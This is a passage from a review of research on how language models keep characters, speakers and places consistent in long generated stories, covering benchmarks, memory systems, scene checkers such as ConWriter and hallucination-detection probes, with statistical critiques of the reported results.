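Each test item for the models had two possible next sentences. After a wallet has moved from a bag to a box, for example, the story could continue with Emma picking it up from the box or from the bag. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 54% with 70 million parameters to 90% with 12 billion. Replacing the objects with made-up words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not just relying on which objects usually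 go in which places.

The comparison with people is not quite fair. The question came after the story, so people seem to have answered from memory, while the models still had the text in their context windows. On the other hand, the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which raised the human averages.

These results don't contradict the studies of boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron measured whether the answers were right, not how the models found them, and a model that looks everything up at the last moment can still answer correctly.

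Their stories also suit that strategy. In every published example, the last sentence that mentions the object also gives its final location. No container moves with an object inside it, so no object changes location without being mentioned. The question asks for a place, so a tag that makes the model avoid the object's name would not block the right answer.

The difference in difficulty probably matters more than the choice of models. Llama 3.3 70B was nearly perfect on the stories, while the similar Llama 3.1 70B often failed after several changes to a box. Drożdż and Heilbron list as open questions whether models use the same mechanisms in stories as with boxes, and how accurate they would be over several chapters.

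### Answering a question and writing a scene

Asking the model about the sale papers prompts it to look up where they are. Someone who asks for the next chapter does not usually ask about the papers, so the model may never check their location.

Word order could affect whether the model gets the location right. In "Anna went to fetch the sale papers from the", the next words depend on where the papers are, so completing the sentence is much like answering a question about their location. The faulty passage begins with "Anna went to the desk at the end of the ward" and mentions the papers only afterwards, when the model has already written the location.

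Drożdż and Heilbron's test with two continuations shows that a model can use an object's location without being asked about it. But the researchers wrote the sentences, and each named the object before its location. A model writing freely might name the location first or not mention the object at all.

Ma and colleagues provide direct evidence from interactive stories, in which the narrator's input included a list of current facts. In a scenario based on *Alien*, Dallas goes from the bridge to a doorway, and the narrator adds, "He's not on the bridge. He's here, waiting." The model left out how Dallas got there, but it had clearly used his earlier location, so it hadn't failed to look it up.

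Whether this is an error is debatable. Readers could easily assume that Dallas had walked from the bridge, and a horror writer might want him to appear without warning. The benchmark counts it as a conflict because its rules require the narrator to establish any change. A clearer example comes from a scenario based on an Indiana Jones film, in which the raft is fully inflated after the rapids but a later scene describes it as deflated without any event to explain the change.

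Ma and colleagues also had a person narrate one scenario, based on *Iron Man*. In one session, the narrator handled all 19 of the player's actions and reached the end of the plot without a conflict. In another, the story lasted the full 100 turns. In the same scenario, the six models lasted between 2 and 73 turns, and none completed more than two of the plot's 13 steps. This reverses the result for short stories, but one scenario with a difficult player is weak evidence about people and models in general.

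Nobody appears to have tested whether models that get a location wrong in a story can still give it correctly when asked. A researcher could give a model the story of the four moves and compare its responses to three prompts: a direct question about where the papers are, the unfinished sentence about fetching them, and a request for a scene in which Anna brings them to Josefa. The test should be run with and without reasoning, since current models can reason before they write. If a model answered "the storeroom" but then wrote a scene in which Anna took the papers from the ward, the problem would be that it did not check their location when writing. If it also got the question wrong, the problem would be that it had lost track of the papers.

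## Methods that keep characters, speakers and places consistent

Methods for preventing these errors do up to four things. They store facts about the story, check a new passage against those facts, repair the passage, or look for warning signs in the model's internal numbers. The table shows what each could do about the three kinds of error:

| Method | Invented character | Misattributed line | Wrong scene reference |
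|---|---|---|---|
| Storing facts | Supplies the right name, but can't stop the model from adding someone | Helps if the notes record who did what | Helps if the notes record where things are |
| Checking a draft | Catches a character who contradicts a stored fact; any other needs a list of everyone introduced so far | Catches a line that conflicts with a stored fact about the speaker | Catches a wrong place if the stored location is current |
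| Repairing a draft | Can replace the character with the right one | Can change the name in the tag or rewrite the line | Can change the place or add a missing journey |
| Watching internal signals | Possible in principle | Doubtful, because the speaker is a real character in the story | Doubtful, because the place is a real place in the story |

A repair also works only if a check has found the error. Speculative naming doesn't help with any of the three problems, because it changes only the characters' names.

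### Storing facts

Wan and Chen's NSTAgent keeps its notes as text. A knowledge graph is a more structured alternative. It represents characters, places and objects as points and connects them with labelled links, such as "father of" between Bram and Josefa. Tan, Campanell and colleagues used one in *Remember Me* (2026) for stories by Claude Haiku 4.5 with chapters of 800 to 1,200 words. After each chapter, a model extracts the characters and relationships and adds them to the graph. The model is instructed to reuse an existing entry when a nickname or a slightly different name refers to the same person. The request for the next chapter includes the last one to three chapters, the graph and a separate list of what chapter one introduced.

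The researchers compared 50 stories written with the graph and 50 written without it. Their measures count which named characters return. If C₁ is the set of characters in chapter one and Cₙ the set in a later chapter, then:

Chapter-one retention = |C₁ ∩ Cₙ| / |C₁|

| Average per chapter | With graph | Without graph | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chapter-one characters present | 0.689 | 0.622 | 0.003 |
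| Share of the previous chapter's characters present | 0.770 | 0.731 | 0.035 |
| Share of chapter-one relationships present | 0.294 | 0.195 | 0.004 |
| New characters | 1.244 | 1.454 | 0.088 |

The last column gives the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the graph had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in new characters is not significant. The other p-values are probably too low, because the tests treat all 501 chapters as independent even though chapters of the same story share a cast.

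Story length explains the difference in new characters per chapter. The stories with the graph had 270 chapters in total and the others had 231. Multiplying each total by that group's average per chapter gives about 336 new characters in both groups, so the graph did not reduce the number of new characters.

Even a large difference would reveal little about invented characters. In the faulty chapter three of the clinic story, all three characters from chapter one are present, so chapter-one retention is 100%. Marta adds one to the count of new characters, but so would a nurse who walks in and explains that Idris hired her that morning. The measure can't distinguish the two because it depends only on which names appear, not on how the text presents them. Giving Bram's confession to Idris doesn't change the scores either, since both men are in the scene.

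Retention is better suited to detecting characters who vanish. In one story written without the graph, a Detective Chen treats the hero as a suspect in chapter two and never appears again. But retention can also be low for a good reason, as when a chapter follows Anna to another town and leaves the others at home.

Storing facts can make an invented character permanent. NarraWorld, the memory system in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, checks each name in a finished passage against its existing records and creates a new record if it finds no match. If the system accepts chapter three with Marta in it, she gets a record and will be listed among the clinic's staff when the model writes chapter four.

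### Which records matter

NarraWorld keeps four kinds of record: facts about the world, each character's beliefs, unresolved developments, and possible continuations. It also groups events into scenes, plotlines and plots. The researchers removed some of these parts in turn and had GPT-5 write 14-chapter stories of at least 40,000 words. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 15 stories per version from 0 to 100 on 16 criteria:

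| Version | All criteria | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Full NarraWorld | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Without characters' beliefs | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| Without possible continuations | 88.7 | 92.1 |
| Without grouping of events | 81.1 | 75.1 |
| Full earlier text instead of NarraWorld | 85.0 | 91.1 |

Grouping events mattered most, evidently because separate facts gave the model too little information about how the story fitted together. Possible continuations made the stories more creative but no more coherent, as might be expected, since they describe events that have not happened.

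However, the judge scored each chapter from that chapter's text alone, and the finished story from a summary. Its coherence scores therefore mostly reflect whether each chapter makes sense by itself. The judge could easily miss an inconsistency between chapters, such as a desk that changes place.

A second test measured contradictions directly in 200 ConStory-Bench stories, also written by GPT-5. The full system had a consistency error density (CED) of 0.185, which rose to 0.315 when the system searched its records without first looking at an overview of their contents. This supports the idea that a request for the next scene is a poor search query, because it rarely includes the facts the scene will need.

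But giving GPT-5 the full earlier text worked nearly as well as NarraWorld, at 0.200. Human readers checked 12 stories from each and found one error in each set, compared with three in 12 stories written with Graphiti, a general-purpose memory graph. The automatic judge had reported eight errors in the same 36 stories. The readers confirmed only four of these and found one that the judge had missed. For stories of about 9,000 words, there is little reason to use an elaborate memory system instead of the full text.

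Details still slipped through. In one NarraWorld story, the cover of a sketchbook changes from green to blue.

### Getting the right fact to the model

A stored fact is useful only if it reaches the model's input. Saifullah and colleagues tested this for their system, Narrative World Model, with 176 questions about five serialised books. Each question needed evidence from at least two chapters. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered every time, but the material it received varied:

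| Material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The system's notes in chapter order, cut to a fixed length | 35.8% |
| Search results from Graphiti | 57.4% |
| All the earlier chapters | 85.2% |
| Search results from Narrative World Model | 89.8% |
| Only the chapters with the answer | 100% |

The first and fourth rows use the same notes. The notes were about 19 times as long as the limit, so in the first row the model received only the notes on roughly the first three chapters. The model answered 101 questions correctly with the search results but not with the shortened notes. For 84 of these, the full notes contained the fact, but only after the point where they were cut off. A story system that pastes its notes into the prompt until the prompt is full could leave out the boatyard desk in the same way.

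The difference between the search results and the full text could be due to chance (p = 0.24). But the search used far fewer tokens than the full text, which had about 80,000. On 576 questions about public-domain books, Narrative World Model led Graphiti by a smaller margin, 62.5% to 51.6%.

Opus was instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. With Graphiti, it abstained on all 64 questions that it answered correctly only with Narrative World Model. One was about a governess who torments the heroine in chapter three and begs for her help in chapter nine. Graphiti returned a single fact, and Opus declined to answer.

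A story system needs to abstain in this way when the nurse's name is missing. But every question in the test had an answer in the book, so abstaining always counted as wrong, and the test does not show how the model would treat a question about someone who does not exist. The test also did not cover generated chapters, where the model has to write prose and can't abstain. Before requesting the chapter, a system could ask "Who does the evening round?" and, if the model answers that the evidence is insufficient, tell the writing model to say "the nurse".

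### Checking a scene before accepting it

ConWriter, by Li and colleagues (a different Li from the lead researcher on ConStory-Bench), checks each scene before the next one begins. It works with an ordinary language model and needs no extra training. For the clinic's third chapter, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The system collects the relevant facts from two memories. The fixed memory holds the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' attributes, the style and the user's instructions. The changing memory holds past events, the current state of people and objects, relationships, times and unresolved matters.
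2. It writes three sets of conditions. Some must hold before the scene (Bram has sold the boat, and Josefa does not know). Others must hold afterwards (Josefa has heard it from her father). The third set lists forbidden changes (someone else turns out to be the seller). If the memories do not support the first set, the scene is not feasible.
3. The model drafts the scene with these conditions in its input, along with advice about mistakes that this particular model tends to make.
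4. The system counts the violated conditions and looks for other errors in the timeline, characters, facts and style. It accepts the scene only if the count is zero.
5. Otherwise, the model rewrites the sentences that caused the violations, and the system checks the scene again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. Once the scene passes, the system extracts what has changed and updates the changing memory.

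Idris's confession would fail step four because it makes a forbidden change. The desk would also fail if the changing memory records it at the boatyard. Marta is harder to catch because none of the published conditions requires the story to have introduced each character. ConWriter, like the ConStory-Bench checker, would catch her only if she contradicts a recorded fact.

A list of known characters would close this gap. The system could compare the names in each draft with the list and flag any that aren't on it. This would also flag legitimate new characters, so the system would then have to check whether the passage presents the person as new or already familiar. The phrase "as she always did" would be evidence that Marta is an error, because it presents her as familiar.

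ConWriter also has an uncertainty monitor, which gives each sentence a risk score based on the probabilities of its tokens. A risky scene gets more checking and repair, but a high score alone does not cause a rewrite. When a model's provider does not supply the probabilities, the monitor uses word variety and punctuation density instead. Either measure seems unlikely to detect an error such as a nurse having the wrong name.

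### How many errors lie behind the percentages

To find out which parts of ConWriter matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 20 stories of at least 3,000 words with each version. The last column is an estimate from the published densities and average lengths:

| Version | CED | Average words | Errors in 20 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConWriter | 0.1335 | 3,643 | 1 |
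| Without changing memory | 0.7499 | 6,738 | 9 or 10 |
| Without structured validation | 0.6843 | 7,724 | about 10 |
| Without uncertainty monitoring | 0.5463 | 7,616 | 9 or 10 |

Every part of the system seems to help, but the versions with parts removed wrote stories about twice as long, so they had more room for errors. If all four versions made errors at the same rate per word, the full system would have had about a 6% chance of making at most one error. The results are too close to tell which part is most important.

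Small numbers also explain the most striking result for Qwen3.5-Plus. At the 3,000-word setting, its CED fell from 0.1657 when the model wrote the story directly to 0.0352 with ConWriter, a reduction of 79%. Each figure is an average over 20 stories, so multiplying by 20 gives the total of the individual densities. If one story has a single error and the rest have none, that total is 10,000 divided by the length of the faulty story:

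- Direct writing: 0.1657 × 20 = 3.314, and 10,000 / 3.314 ≈ 3,020 words
- ConWriter: 0.0352 × 20 = 0.704, and 10,000 / 0.704 ≈ 14,200 words

The average lengths rule out a second error in either set, so each set of 20 stories contains exactly one detected error. ConWriter's happened to be in a story nearly five times as long as the one requested, and the whole 79% comes from that extra length.

Other settings give better evidence. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, errors fell from about 10 to 1 at 3,000 words and from 16 to 8 at 12,000 words, where both methods produced stories of almost the same length. Across all three main models and all three lengths, the published figures imply roughly 57 errors in 180 stories for direct writing and 22 for ConWriter. ConWriter probably reduces the errors that the checker can find, but the percentage for any single setting is unreliable.

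The researchers compared ConWriter with DOME, which combines stored facts with an outline that it expands as the story develops. DOME's density was lower than that of direct writing in five of the nine settings and higher in four, about what chance would produce. They suggest that an outline and stored facts can hinder a strong model if nothing checks that its scenes follow them.

Checking uses many tokens. On five continuation stories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about 496,000 tokens per story with ConWriter, compared with 63,000 for direct writing and 90,000 for DOME.

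### When repairs go wrong

Fixing a contradiction can still leave the story wrong. Suppose a checker reports that Idris, the nurse, did not sell the boat. The model could change his line to "Your father sold the boat in March." This agrees with chapter two, but Josefa's father, Bram, came to the clinic to tell her himself, and now Idris has told her instead. ConWriter's end-of-scene conditions could catch this if they specify who has to break the news.

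False alarms are a more common danger, and they lead the model to rewrite correct sentences. Wan and Chen's judge, for example, wrongly labelled a quarter of the harmless pairs in its test as the kind of contradiction being tested. Most reports from one detector that Argese and colleagues tried were also false alarms, and another detector flagged names that were in the source paper.

Some models also respond badly to repeated correction. With ConWriter, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix the reported errors, or fixed them and then missed the required length. The system worked with GPT-5 at 3,000 words, where errors fell from two to one, but not reliably at 6,000 or 12,000. If no attempt at a scene succeeds, ConWriter leaves it out of both the story and the memory. This keeps false facts out of the memory, but later chapters may refer to a scene that readers never saw.

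### Warning signs inside the model

Checking a finished scene requires extra model calls. A probe can run while the model is still writing, because it uses numbers the model has already computed. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag false names, dates and citations in long factual answers.

They first had several open models answer thousands of questions in detail. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date or other entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers treated both of the last two labels as hallucinations. The simplest probe is a single formula applied to the numbers hᵢ at token i, near the end of the model's layers:

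pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens, since the error may be in only one of them. A second version also trains small additions to the model's earlier layers. These additions improve detection but can change what the model writes.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the second version had 0.90. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. A method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ had an AUC of 0.71.

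These scores are good, but the probe would still raise many false alarms in a novel. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the better probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. In a chapter with 200 mentions of people and places, two of them wrong, it would flag one or two of the errors and about 20 correct mentions. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

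*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes probes that detect hallucinated entities and other probes that grade a model's attempts to correct or withdraw them. A story system could use both kinds of probe to choose between possible repairs.

### Can a probe work when everyone is fictional?

A web search would find no support for Anna, Idris or Marta, so all three would get the same label in the data used to train these probes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes statements about fictional things as neither true nor false, but notes that a model may recognise many of them from its training. That recognition might help with Sherlock Holmes, but it can't help with the staff of a clinic that exists only in the current story.

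Whether a probe could still work depends on what it has learned to detect. If it responds to names that the model does not recognise from training, it will flag the whole cast or otherwise fail to tell the characters apart. If it responds to a more general sign that the model is making something up, it might react to Marta but not to Idris. The probes for Llama 3.3 70B provide some evidence for a general signal, since they also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, with an AUC of about 0.87, despite being trained without any mathematics.

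Probes trained on one set of questions often do badly on another, according to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026). More flexible probes did better than a conventional type in five of six such tests, but all six used questions about real-world facts. Obeso and colleagues say that their method does not target text that contradicts a supplied source and may miss false relationships between real things. The misplaced desk and the confession are both false relationships, because the desk and Idris exist in the story and only the connection is wrong in each case.

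To test the case of Marta, researchers could write two versions of the clinic story, only one of which introduces her in chapter one, and give the model the same sentence about her evening round in chapter three of both. A useful probe would give her name a higher score in the version that never introduced her. If the probe failed, they could train a new one with labels based on the earlier chapters instead of the web.

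Even then, a checker that reads the source may be the better choice. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested ways to detect errors that Llama 3.1 8B made in questions about scientists. On questions where the model had shown it could retrieve the relevant facts separately, the best method based on internal signals had an AUC of 0.73. A checker that could read the scientists' full profiles and compare the possible answers reached 0.93. In a story, the earlier chapters correspond to the profiles, and a writing system normally stores those chapters even when it leaves them out of the prompt.
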